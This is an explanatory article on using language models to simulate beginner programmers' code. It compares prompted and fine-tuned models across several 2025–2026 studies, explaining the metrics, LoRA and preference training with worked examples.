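# Why prompted language models write polished code when asked to imitate people, and what fine-tuning on human code changes

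## What are prompting and fine-tuning, and how is the human likeness of code measured?

A simulated student is a computer model that imitates a learner. Given a programming exercise, it should return the kind of code a learner would hand in, mistakes included. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work in the early 1980s that treated pupils' errors as systematic "bugs" in a procedure. Researchers wrote these early models by hand as explicit rules, which made them easy to interpret but hard to extend to new subjects.

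Many researchers now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, instead, and they have two main ways to make one imitate a beginner. Prompting means describing the beginner in the text given to the model. Fine-tuning means training the model further on code that real beginners wrote. In *PARASTUDENT*, Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) used homework from an introductory Python course and found that a prompted model usually returns correct, tidy code at the first attempt, whereas a smaller model fine-tuned on real submissions reproduces many of the students' errors, their uneven style and their slow progress.

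### Why anyone wants a model that codes like a beginner

Experiments with real students are slow and expensive. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* that many developers therefore train and test their AI tutors on simulated students, often a chatbot with a simple prompt, and that hardly anyone checks whether the chatbot resembles a student. Niousha and colleagues intend their own simulator for the fairly narrow job of sorting an AI tutor's hints before real students receive them. If the simulated students ignore or misapply a hint, an instructor can look at that hint first.

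Another use is to anticipate errors on an exercise that no class has tried yet. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* that real wrong answers accumulate only after a teacher has assigned the exercise to many students. By then it is too late to prepare hints for the first of them. Inserting random bugs into a correct program doesn't solve this, because the mistakes have to be ones that a person with a partial understanding would make.

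Synthetic records could also replace real records of student work, most of which are not shared because of privacy rules and the cost of annotation. However, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on student records may memorise parts of them and reproduce them later. Koutcheme, Leinonen and Hellas (2026), in *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners*, favour small models with downloadable weights because a university can train and run these on its own machines and need not send student work to a company.

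*Too Smart for Its Own Good* (2026) adds teacher training to the list of uses. A simulated student that is too capable could do harm there. Yuan and colleagues imagine one that appears to master a difficult concept after a single simple hint. A trainee who practised on it would wrongly learn that simple hints are enough.

### How a language model continues a text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33 and "your" with 0.15. To generate text, the computer draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of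 its tokens at each step. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At temperature zero, the computer always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same program every time, and any variety has to come from something other than the draw.

Code is text, so all of this applies to programs. After the characters `return total/`, a model might give `count` a probability of 0.7 and `len` a probability of 0.02. These probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set by training. Prompting changes the text, while fine-tuning changes the weights.

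Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large collection of books, web pages, forum discussions and code. The result is called a base model (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they adjust its weights using example answers, human preferences or automatic checks. This makes helpful and accurate responses, including correct code, more likely. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which is what nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using.

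A persona prompt specifies whom the model should act as. Niousha and colleagues tell their model that it is simulating a student in an introductory Python course, and add, "As a novice student, your attempts may include mistakes or partial fixes." The prompt also includes the exercise and up to ten of the real student's earlier attempts. Samples of the desired behaviour in a prompt are called in-context examples. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which fourteen sample conversations were enough to make a base model act as a rudimentary assistant, with no change to its weights.

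### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, either a base model or an instruction-tuned one, and continues its training on a narrower collection. For a simulated student, that collection pairs each exercise with what students actually submitted. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective in its general form, which is to choose the weights that maximise

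Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

summed over every token of every example. Here x is the context, meaning the exercise and any earlier attempts, and yₜ is the t-th token of the student's program. In words, training adjusts the weights until the tokens that students really typed become as probable as possible. Suppose a student typed `len` where the model gave it a probability of 0.02. The penalty is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the penalty is down to about 0.7.

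The formula does not take into account whether the program works. If `len` was a mistake, training makes it more probable, just as it would a correct token. Koutcheme and colleagues also include in the context the replies of the autograder, the software that runs tests on each submission, but they compute the penalty only on the student's code.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which uses less memory by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. The weights of one layer form a table W with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, against 16.8 million in W. B starts out as all zeros, so training begins from exactly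 the original model. The method is based on the assumption that adapting a model to a new task takes only a simple change to its weights. Hu and colleagues found that the add-on could be as small as 0.01% of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

All this makes fine-tuning feasible for a university department. Niousha and colleagues used LoRA with r = 16 and needed a total of 12.54 hours of computing on a single graphics processor.

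### One exercise, three programs

One small exercise is to write a function `mean_positive(nums)` that returns the average of the positive numbers in a list, or 0 if the list has none. A polished solution might look like this.

```python
def mean_positive(nums):
    positives = [n for n in nums if n > 0]
    if not positives:
        return 0
    return sum(positives) / len(positives)
```

A beginner's first attempt might look like this.

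```python
def mean_positive(nums):
    total=0
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        if nums[i]>0:
            total=total+nums[i]
    return total/len(nums)
```

After seeing that some tests fail, the same beginner submits a revision.

```python
def mean_positive(nums):
    total=0
    count=0
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        if nums[i]>0:
            total=total+nums[i]
            count=count+1
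    return total/count
```

The autograder runs four tests. The list `[2, 4]` should give 3, `[4, -2]` should give 4, and both `[-1, -3]` and the empty list should give 0.

| | Polished solution | First attempt | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Main fault | none | divides by the length of the whole list | crashes if no number is positive |
| PEP 8 breaches | 0 | 3 | 5 |
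| Lines of code | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Syntax-tree depth | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Syntax-tree width | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The pass rate is the share of tests that a program passes. The first attempt gets `[4, -2]` wrong, crashes on the empty list, and passes `[-1, -3]` by luck, because 0 divided by 2 is 0. The revision fixes `[4, -2]` but fails `[-1, -3]`, where it now divides by zero. The pass rate therefore stays at 0.5, although the student has understood something new. A program that contained only `return 0` would also score 0.5.

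This is why researchers look at error types. A syntax error stops a program from running, a runtime error makes it crash partway, and a logical error lets it finish with the wrong answer. Keramati and colleagues discard programs that do not compile and sort the faults in the rest into eight categories, including faulty conditions, misunderstandings of the task and neglected boundary cases. In their terms, the first attempt probably contains a misunderstanding about what to average, and the revision a neglected boundary case.

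PEP 8, the official style guide for Python, recommends, for example, a space on either side of the sign in an assignment or a comparison. The beginner leaves these spaces out three times and then five. Such breaches don't affect what the program does, but they matter here because real beginners often commit them. Niousha and colleagues count them with a standard checking tool.

A syntax tree represents the structure of a program, with each part placed below the part that contains it. The figures in the table are based on whole statements only. The function is at the top, the statements directly inside it are on the next level, and so on. Depth is the number of levels, and width is the largest number of statements on any one level. Real tools also count the parts of each statement, so their figures are higher.

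### Comparing one program with another

Tree edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one syntax tree into another. On the simplified trees, the beginner's two attempts are 3 edits apart, because the revision adds two `count` lines and changes the `return`. The first attempt is 5 edits from the polished solution, and the revision is 7. The revision is closer to the right idea but further from the polished solution, which is one reason why distance from a polished solution is a poor measure of progress.

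Keramati and colleagues use the distance to measure both the diversity of a model's faulty programs (the average distance between them) and how student-like each one is (its distance to the nearest real submission). Comparing every pair would take too long, so they first pick the 100 student programs that share the most tokens with the model's program. Both measures are needed because a hundred copies of one typical student program would be at distance zero from real code but would show a teacher only one mistake.

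CodeBLEU compares a program with a reference program in four ways and combines the scores. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, define the parts as follows:

- the overlap of short sequences of tokens;
- the overlap of single tokens, with the programming language's keywords weighted five times as heavily as the rest;
- the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the candidate;
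- the share of its data-flow links, which record where each variable gets its value.

In one example from Ren and colleagues, the four scores are 75.43, 74.91, 61.90 and 66.67, and weighting them equally gives 69.73. The data-flow score is included because the other three can miss a serious difference. Ren and colleagues also show two averaging programs that differ only in whether they return `x` or `y`. The programs compute different things, but the token match is still 95.47 and the tree match 100.

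Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU to score programs by comparing them with good ones. In student simulation, the reference is the student's actual submission, so a high score means the model's code closely resembles the student's, which may be bad. Koutcheme and colleagues combine CodeBLEU with a measure they call grade proximity, which is 1 minus the difference between the pass rates of the model's code and the student's. If a model returns the polished solution where the student submitted the first attempt, grade proximity is 0.5.

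### Comparing a simulated class with a real one

Suppose half the students pass none of the tests on an exercise and the other half pass all of them. The average pass rate is 0.5, but no student scores near it. A simulator could reproduce the average without reproducing the spread of scores, or reproduce the spread without reproducing each student's result.

The usual measure for comparing the spread of real and simulated pass rates is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount the simulated pass rates would have to move to match the real distribution. Suppose half of the real pass rates are 0 and half are 1. If the model always passes every test, half of its pass rates have to move from 1 to 0, so the distance is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A model that always passes exactly half of the tests matches the real average, but all of its pass rates have to move by 0.5, so its distance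 is also 0.5.

For individual students, Niousha and colleagues use the mean absolute error. They pair each generated program with the one the imitated student submitted at the same attempt, and average the sizes of the differences. Four imaginary simulators show how the measures can give different results.

| Simulator | Error in the average | Wasserstein distance | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
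| Always passes every test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always passes half of the tests | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right mix of results, given to students at random | 0 | 0 | 0.5 (expected) |
| Right result for every student | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On any paired data, the error in the average is at most the Wasserstein distance, which is at most the mean absolute error. The second inequality holds because the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average difference over all ways of pairing real programs with simulated ones, and pairing each student's program with its own simulation is only one of those ways. A close match for individual students therefore guarantees a close match for the population, but the population can match perfectly even when the prediction for every student is wrong.

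The population measure also has a gap, because researchers usually compute the distance for one property at a time. A simulator could match the real pass rates and the real counts of PEP 8 violations but put the untidy style on the wrong programs.

Embedding coverage is meant to compare whole programs. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a program as a point in space, with similar programs close together. Niousha and colleagues use embeddings with 1,024 dimensions. For each generated program, they find the k nearest student programs, with k set to 5 or 10, and then report the share of all student programs that were found at least once. If a model writes the same polished solution a hundred times, every copy has the same ten nearest neighbours when k is 10, so only ten student programs are covered, however large the class. The measure has no distance cut-off, so those ten count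 as covered even if they are far away. Niousha and colleagues also report the distance between each generated program and its real counterpart, which partly guards against this problem.

Koutcheme and colleagues use "coverage" for a different measure, here called step coverage. They give the model the early part of a real submission stream, which is one student's ordered attempts at one exercise. The model then continues the stream for up to five attempts, stopping once it produces a fully correct program. Step coverage is the share of the student's remaining attempts for which the model also produced an attempt. If the student needed five more attempts and the model solved the exercise on its first, step coverage is 0.2. Koutcheme and colleagues compute CodeBLEU and grade proximity only on the attempts that both the student and the model made, so models with different step coverage are scored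 on different sets of attempts, and their other scores are not strictly comparable.

Which kind of match matters depends on the use. Yuan and colleagues distinguish simulating performance at one moment from simulating learning over time. A teacher estimating how hard a new exercise is may only need pass rates that match at the population level. Testing a tutor's hints requires more, because the simulated student has to respond to a particular hint roughly as a learner with the same code would. Even an ideal simulator would have a mean absolute error above zero when compared with real students, because a student who met the same exercise afresh might well write something different.

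## What did the first direct comparison find?

In the first version of ParaStudent (July 2025), Niousha and colleagues gave the same programming exercises to a model they had fine-tuned on students' homework and to two models they had only prompted. On exercises that appeared in its training data, the fine-tuned model wrote code much closer to the students' than the prompted models did. On unfamiliar exercises, the result depended on how much of the student's own work the model was given.

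Niousha and colleagues describe ParaStudent as the first study to fine-tune language models specifically to generate student code and follow students' progress. But *KASER* (Duan, Fernandez and Lan, 2026) cites work from 2022 that had already trained GPT-2, a much older model, to predict students' programs. *Large Language Models for In-Context Student Modeling* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2024) had also compared how well prompted and fine-tuned models imitate students who use blocks of code to steer a figure through a maze. That study fine-tuned the models on expert solutions, however, because they were still poor at the mazes. On one maze, this raised the score of GPT-3.5's imitations from 0.14 to 0.82, close to the 0.85 of human tutors. Apparently a model has to understand an exercise before it can imitate a particular student's mistakes. ParaStudent seems to be new in directly comparing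 prompting and fine-tuning on real students' programs.

### The data and the two experiments

The data are 689,023 submissions by 5,478 students to 33 problems in CS 61A, an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, over four semesters in 2021 and 2022. Niousha and colleagues left out later semesters because students might have used ChatGPT. The course's autograder gives immediate feedback and has no hidden tests, so students can resubmit until their code passes every test.

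The training set has 244,483 submissions. The two main test sets contain only submissions by students from later semesters, whose work was not in the training set. One has 1,610 submissions to problems that also occur in the training set (old problems), and the other has 4,547 submissions to problems that do not (new problems). The fine-tuned model was trained on many other students' mistakes on the old problems, but on the new ones it has to apply what it learned about beginners in general.

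Niousha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 Coder 7B, a base model with about seven billion weights that anyone can download. They compared it with the instruction-tuned version of the same model (here called prompted Qwen) and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The system prompt, which sets the model's role, is a single sentence that describes the model as "a helpful assistant simulating a student" in an introductory Python course. The rest of the prompt contains the exercise, some code supplied by the course, and instructions on format. It does not mention mistakes or include examples of other students' attempts at the exercise.

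In the snapshot experiment, the model writes a student's first, middle or last submission to a problem. Without context, the prompt contains only the exercise and the name of the stage, so it is the same for every student. With context, the prompt also includes a program the student wrote at the same stage of an exercise from an earlier homework.

The next-attempt experiment produced the clearest differences. In it, the model sees the student's real last attempt, or the last three, and writes the next one. Context here means the corresponding series of the student's submissions to an earlier exercise.

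| Next-attempt experiment | Students | Fine-tuned Qwen | Prompted Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, old problems | 9.8% | 10.5% | 24.6% | 96.7% |
| Pass rate, new problems | 12.1% | 6.3% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| PEP 8 breaches, old problems (spread) | 6.92 (3.65) | 7.00 (3.57) | 5.79 (2.71) | 7.00 (3.18) |
| PEP 8 breaches, new problems (spread) | 9.44 (6.02) | 9.37 (6.00) | 8.27 (3.24) | 8.57 (1.61) |

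The spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual programs typically lie from the average.

### Correctness

On new problems, GPT-4.1 passed 100% of the tests, the students passed 12.1%, and the fine-tuned model passed 6.3%. The students' figure is low because it covers every submission, so a student who needs ten attempts contributes nine failures and one success. When GPT-4.1 was shown a failed submission and asked for the student's next attempt, it solved the exercise.

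Prompted Qwen failed much more often than GPT-4.1, but not necessarily because it was imitating anyone, since a model of its size gets some exercises wrong anyway. The snapshot experiment supports this reading. On old problems, the students' errors became rarer from the first submission to the last, and so did the fine-tuned model's, but prompted Qwen's mix of errors stayed about the same at all three stages.

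On new problems, the fine-tuned model had a different weakness. Its first submissions contained roughly the errors that students make, but its last submissions were wrong too often because it was worse at learning when students reach a correct solution.

The pass rates on old problems match closely at the population level. For individual submissions, the fine-tuned model's pass rate was off by an average of 0.11 on old problems and 0.12 on new ones, compared with 0.87 and 0.88 for GPT-4.1. A simulator whose programs failed every test would do just as well as the fine-tuned model, because its average error would equal the students' average pass rate, which is 0.098 on old problems and 0.121 on new ones.

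The fine-tuned model was better than chance at reproducing which attempts succeed. If it had produced the same share of passing programs on old problems at random, its average error would have been about 0.18, assuming that every program passes either all tests or none. Still, the pass rates are weak evidence that it can predict a particular student's result.

### Style

The final programs that prompted Qwen wrote for old problems, without context, had 5.00 PEP 8 breaches on average and a spread of zero. In other words, every program had exactly five. The students' final programs had 7.49 on average, with a spread of 4.69. (The checking tool counts small matters of spacing and blank lines, so even tidy programs collect a few breaches.)

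The experiment's design explains part of this uniformity. Without context, the prompt contains nothing about the individual student, so two programs for the same exercise can differ only through random token sampling. But the fine-tuned model had no more information than prompted Qwen and used the same sampling settings, and its programs had 6.22 breaches with a spread of 2.08. That spread is less than half the students' but clearly above zero.

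Giving the models one earlier program by the same student raised prompted Qwen's spread from zero to 1.99 and the fine-tuned model's from 2.08 to 3.45. The fine-tuned model's average also moved close to the students', to 7.18. However, it often wrote untidy code for the wrong students, and its error in the number of breaches for individual students rose from 3.80 to 4.40, slightly worse than GPT-4.1's 4.20.

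Niousha and colleagues also compute a style score from a program's length in characters and lines and the depth, width and size of its syntax tree. They combine these measurements using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most from one program to the next. Longer and more elaborate code scores higher, and the score has little to do with tidiness. On old problems without context, the students' final programs scored 0.89 on average and the fine-tuned model's scored 0.41. The prompted models' programs were considerably more concise, averaging −0.64 for Qwen and −0.96 for GPT-4.1.

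In the next-attempt experiment on old problems, GPT-4.1's code was no cleaner than the students' when measured by average PEP 8 violations. GPT-4.1 and the fine-tuned model both averaged 7.00, and the students averaged 6.92. The models differed only when each program was compared with the one the student actually wrote. GPT-4.1's count was off by 3.50 violations and the fine-tuned model's by 1.12.

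### Progress from one attempt to the next

The students' pass rates rose over a submission stream, their programs grew longer or more elaborate, and most of their edits were small. The fine-tuned model showed all three tendencies. GPT-4.1's pass rate was near 100% from the start, and prompted Qwen's stayed between about 25% and 50%. Both prompted models also changed much more of the code between attempts. Niousha and colleagues measured this by counting the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one submission into the next.

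However, much of the fine-tuned model's progress came from the students, because at each step it received the student's real earlier attempts instead of its own. If it wrote something odd at the third attempt, it still began the fourth from real student code, so its errors could not build up. Niousha and colleagues acknowledge this and leave generating whole streams to later work. Koutcheme and colleagues have since run their models over several steps in a row.

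The study lacks a useful baseline, a rule that returns the student's last attempt unchanged. Such a rule would make no edits, would probably come close to the student's style, and would reproduce the rise in pass rates one attempt late. Seeing the last attempt seems to matter a great deal. The fine-tuned model's error in PEP 8 breaches for individual students was around 4 in the snapshot experiment on old problems, where it saw no earlier attempt at the exercise, and 1.12 in the next-attempt experiment.

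But the prompted models received the same attempts, and their code still differed much more from what the student wrote next. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model something about how beginners revise, even if it was mainly that they leave most of the program unchanged.

### Where the prompted models did as well or better

The results are much more mixed for embedding coverage, the share of real student programs that lie near some generated program. The averages below are over the three stages of the snapshot experiment, with and without context. The easier problems are a second pair of more introductory test sets.

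| Average embedding coverage | Fine-tuned Qwen | Prompted Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old problems | 71.9% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| New problems | 55.4% | 39.8% | 65.4% |
| Easier old problems | 70.4% | 25.5% | 21.6% |
| Easier new problems | 63.9% | 64.2% | 30.8% |

On old problems, the fine-tuned model leads prompted Qwen by 20.0 percentage points. Niousha and colleagues report an average gain of 15.6 points, but their detailed figures do not support this. A gap of 15.6 points does appear in the results for single stages, such as the last submission without context.

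On the harder set of new problems, GPT-4.1 had the highest coverage at every stage, with and without context. On the easier set, its coverage fell to less than half that level, and prompted Qwen matched the fine-tuned model. Because a different prompted model matched or beat the fine-tuned one on each set, these results are not enough to conclude that GPT-4.1 is generally better at anticipating students' work on new exercises.

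Nearly all of the model's programs are correct, yet they cover many faulty ones, probably because the embedding captures a program's general approach better than whether the program works. A student's attempt with one wrong comparison may lie very close to the correct solution that uses the same loop. Coverage can therefore be high even if the model reproduces none of the students' errors.

These percentages also come from few programs. The figures for old problems are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that there were 45 student programs at each stage and that one program changes a figure by 2.2 points. For the last submission with context, the fine-tuned model covered 73.3% and GPT-4.1 covered 71.1%, a difference of one program.

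The lowest possible coverage is also above zero, because even a model that wrote the same program every time would cover ten student programs. On the easier old problems, prompted Qwen's coverage for the middle submission without context was 14.1%. The figures for that stage fit a group of 71 student programs, and 14.1% of 71 is ten, the minimum. This is about as clear a case of mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on a few typical answers, as this measure can show.

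On the main set of old problems, context raised average coverage by 13 points for prompted Qwen and 10 for prompted GPT-4.1, compared with 6 for the fine-tuned model. On new problems, it lowered GPT-4.1's coverage at all three stages.

The fine-tuned model also lost its lead in style score on new problems. Without context, its final programs averaged −0.13, further from the students' 0.78 than GPT-4.1's 0.30 or prompted Qwen's 0.13. It also had the largest error for individual students, with and without context. All three models wrote shorter or simpler final programs than the students.

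Niousha and colleagues repeated part of the snapshot experiment with three other fine-tuned models. On old problems with context, the models' average coverage was between 74% and 79%, and the smallest, with three billion weights, did best. The gain on old problems therefore doesn't depend on one particular model or on model size. On new problems, all three scored below GPT-4.1. Final programs from the model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 had an average of 13.20 PEP 8 violations, compared with 8.79 in the students' programs.

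### What the comparison cannot settle

All the students took the same course at one university. The later semesters provide new students, but the teaching, the programming language and the kind of exercise hardly change. Niousha and colleagues have published their code but withhold the students' submissions and the generated programs to protect the students' privacy, so other researchers can't recompute the results.

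The comparison also varies both the method and the starting model. The fine-tuned model started from the base version of Qwen, whereas the prompted Qwen had already gone through post-training, so some of the difference between them might come from the starting model. Separating the two effects would also require prompting the base model and fine-tuning the instruction-tuned one. Duan and colleagues did the latter on two other collections of student code. Fine-tuning still beat prompting the same model, although it seldom predicted a student's specific errors.

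The models also had very unequal information. The fine-tuned model had learned from hundreds of thousands of real submissions, including many to the very problems in one of the test sets. The prompted models were given at most a handful of programs by the student in question. The comparison would have been more even if the prompt had included other students' wrong answers to the same exercise. Niousha and colleagues tested one short instruction on two models, neither of which was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers have since tried much richer prompts.

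These limits matter for the conclusion that Niousha and colleagues draw. They note that prompted models tend to produce correct, concise code and that fine-tuned models capture the messiness of learning, then write, "These implicit patterns cannot be easily simulated through prompting." An implicit pattern is a regularity that the prompt does not state, such as how often a student forgets a boundary case or how little of a program they change at a time.

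The word "easily" allows that a longer or better prompt, or a more capable model, might produce the patterns. Showing that no prompt could produce them would require ruling out every prompt or giving a reason why prompting must fail, and the experiments do neither. Some of the patterns were also implicit only because the prompt left them out. It could have told the model that beginners make mistakes, for example, but it didn't. Elsewhere Niousha and colleagues call fine-tuning "essential for modeling realistic student behavior", but their results better support the weaker claim with "easily" in it.

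### The 2026 revision

In 2026 the team rebuilt the study around sorting an AI tutor's hints. The new data come from the same course in the spring semesters of 2024 and 2025, when students could ask the tutor for comments. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, and the prompt now included the sentence about a novice's mistakes.

Even with the tutor's comments about mistakes in the prompt, GPT-5's simulated pass rates on new problems were far from the real ones, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.56. The two main fine-tuned models had distances of 0.007 and 0.036, close to a perfect match for the population. Their error for individual submissions was much larger, at 0.29 and 0.27, but still about half of GPT-5's 0.58.

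A prompted model no longer had the highest embedding coverage on new problems. On one such problem, without the tutor's comments, both fine-tuned models covered 98.1% of the students' programs, while the best prompted model covered 74.8%. However, the revised experiments always give the model the student's earlier attempts, and they do not repeat the snapshot experiment, in which GPT-4.1 had done better.

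The team then tested whether it could use the simulations to identify the students who make good use of feedback. For each sentence of the tutor's comments, a language model judged whether the student's next edit responded to it and, if so, whether the edit was correct. The team averaged these judgements over each submission stream to get one score for relevance and another for successful use. It computed the same scores for the simulated students and checked whether these simulated scores separated the real streams above the median from the rest.

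The comparison uses the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen stream from the upper group gets a higher simulated score than one from the lower group. Guessing would give 0.5. The better fine-tuned model reached 0.80 for both relevance and successful use. The prompted models reached 0.76 to 0.77 for relevance but only 0.52 to 0.55 for successful use. Prompted models apparently predict fairly well which comments a student will act on, but their revisions succeed too often to show which students will act on them and still get the code wrong.

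## Has the gap appeared again with other courses and newer models?

The gap between prompted and fine-tuned models has appeared again with a different course, a different research team and somewhat newer models. Koutcheme and colleagues, at Aalto University in Finland, found it in Python submissions from the United States Air Force Academy. Niousha, Kang and Norouzi (2026), in *INSIDE the Student's Mind*, found it with GPT-5, but two of them also worked on ParaStudent and their data come from the same Berkeley course.

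The strongest prompted models in these studies, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. Prompting did better when researchers tested newer models on related tasks, but apparently they have not yet tested these models on writing a beginner's successive submissions.

### The Air Force Academy data

Koutcheme and colleagues trained their models on 1,762 submission streams by 448 students from spring 2021 and tested them on 1,000 streams from spring 2022. They used only medium-sized exercises, which take 10 to 50 lines of code, and chose the exercise with the most submissions from each lesson. The streams are long, averaging about 20 attempts.

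The team removed every program that didn't compile, so the data contain no syntax errors. This probably favours the prompted models, which rarely make them. The team also dropped streams in which the student never passed a test, because these often come from students who weren't seriously trying. Of the 1,000 test streams, 981 end with a fully correct program, so the results apply mainly to students who eventually succeed.

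### How a submission stream becomes a dialogue

Chatbots process conversations in which a user and an assistant take turns. Koutcheme and colleagues put the students' records into this format, with the autograder as the user and the student as the assistant. The first user turn contains the exercise, and the student's attempts then alternate with the autograder's replies.

In the paper's example, a student has to write a function that averages a list. The student sets a running total to the first number, adds every number in the list, including the first, and then tries to divide a variable called `average` that doesn't exist. The autograder reports a runtime error. The student corrects the name but passes only one test out of eight, because the first number is still counted twice. The third attempt starts the total at zero and passes all eight.

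A model trained on such dialogues can learn how students respond to a particular error message. To measure the effect of the replies, the team also trained models on the attempts alone, as in ParaStudent. Including the replies improved the results slightly. For Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, grade proximity rose from 0.763 to 0.782 and CodeBLEU from 0.695 to 0.704.

The study also avoids a weakness of ParaStudent, which compared a fine-tuned base model with a prompted instruction-tuned one. Here, both versions of each Qwen model start from the same weights, so the difference between them comes from training on student records.

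### Preference training

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of what the student wrote. Koutcheme and colleagues added a second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. Developers usually use DPO to improve a model's answers, so the preferred text is the better answer. Here, the preferred text is the student's real next attempt, and the rejected text is that student's first later attempt with a different grade. After the runtime error in the averaging example, the preferred program passes a single test, and the rejected program is the correct one.

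The penalty for each pair is

−log σ(r(next) − r(later)), where r(program) = β log [P(program | history) / P₀(program | history)]

P is the probability the model now gives the program, and P₀ is the probability it gave before preference training. The constant β, set to 0.5, controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

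When training starts, P equals P₀, so both values of r are zero and the penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the real next attempt ten times as probable and leaves the later one unchanged, r(next) rises to 1.15 and the penalty falls to 0.27. Making the later program ten times less probable instead lowers the penalty by the same amount. Since grades mostly rise over a stream, the later, rejected program is usually the better one, and the model learns not to skip ahead.

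The team also tried DAPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote four candidate programs at a time. A candidate earned two points if its syntax tree matched that of the student's next attempt and one point if it only received the same grade, and it lost a point if it did not compile. DAPO did not consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the team was able to train on only two positions in each stream.

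### Five steps on the model's own output

In ParaStudent, the model always saw the student's real earlier attempts, so its errors could not build up. Koutcheme and colleagues instead let the model continue a real stream for up to five steps, building on its own output. They ran each generated program through the autograder, then added the program and the autograder's reply to the next prompt.

| Model | Step coverage | Grade proximity | CodeBLEU |
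|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-5-mini | 0.340 | 0.549 | 0.433 |
| Prompted Qwen3-4B | 0.528 | 0.690 | 0.491 |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.570 | 0.733 | 0.581 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 0.922 | 0.782 | 0.704 |
| Preference-trained Qwen3-4B | 0.982 | 0.797 | 0.700 |
| Preference-trained Qwen3-8B | 0.957 | 0.796 | 0.714 |

GPT-5-mini, the best coder of the three prompted models, scored lowest on all three measures. It often solved the exercise within a step or two, so its continuation ended while the real student still had attempts left. Koutcheme and colleagues suggest that the prompted Qwen models did better because they are less capable and make genuine mistakes, some of which resemble the students'.

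The grades support this explanation. Real students' grades rise over a stream, but each prompted model's grades were about the same wherever in the stream it started. GPT-5-mini's grades were nearly perfect throughout, and the Qwen models' grades were lower. It seems that all three models generated attempts at a correct solution and that the Qwen models often failed.

The prompt may have encouraged this. In their example, the team described the model as a first-year novice but then asked it to "solve the given programming assignment(s)", without mentioning mistakes. GPT-5-mini also ran at its minimal reasoning setting. The result therefore shows how one fairly simple prompt performs, and asking for a plausible failed attempt might have given higher step coverage.

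A model can also easily raise its step coverage by failing. If it always wrote broken code, it would never finish early, so its step coverage would be 1.0. A rule that kept resubmitting the student's last incorrect program would also score 1.0, but this study, too, lacks that baseline. The preference-trained model scored 0.982 partly because the team had trained it not to skip ahead.

The other two measures are better evidence that the attempts resemble the student's. Fine-tuning clearly improved both, but preference training added little. It raised the 4B model's grade proximity from 0.782 to 0.797 and slightly lowered its CodeBLEU. The team did no statistical tests, so differences this small may be due to chance.

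### Why the quality scores need care

Grade proximity and CodeBLEU are calculated only for steps where both the student and the model made an attempt. Suppose a student's five remaining attempts pass 20%, 40%, 40%, 80% and 100% of the tests, and a model solves the exercise immediately. Only the first step counts, so the model's grade proximity is 0.2. If its correct program were also compared with the student's other four attempts, the average would be 0.56, because those attempts pass more tests. Leaving out unmatched steps can therefore lower the grade proximity of a model that finishes early.

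The effect on CodeBLEU is probably the opposite. Similarity to the student's code declines over a continuation. For the fine-tuned models, the average for the later steps is about 0.13 lower than the score for the first. GPT-5-mini skipped most of the later, harder steps and still had the lowest CodeBLEU. Its code is therefore probably at least as unlike the students' as the score suggests, whereas the gap in grade proximity may be exaggerated.

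### Writing the student's thoughts before the code

Two students can submit the same wrong program for different reasons, so in the INSIDE study, Niousha and colleagues trained models to write a student's inner reasoning before the code. They trained on 6,911 submissions from spring 2025 and tested on 6,316 from spring 2024. The records include comments from the course's AI tutor.

The students had not recorded their thoughts, so the team asked GPT-5 to reconstruct them. GPT-5 received a student's earlier attempts, the tutor's comments and the student's next attempt. It summarised what the student seemed to understand, feel and intend, then wrote a short first-person monologue that could have led to that next attempt. The team fine-tuned smaller models to produce the monologue and the code from only the earlier attempts and comments.

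The monologues are therefore guesses by a language model that already had the outcome. Niousha and colleagues acknowledge that the monologues may be more coherent than a real beginner's thinking.
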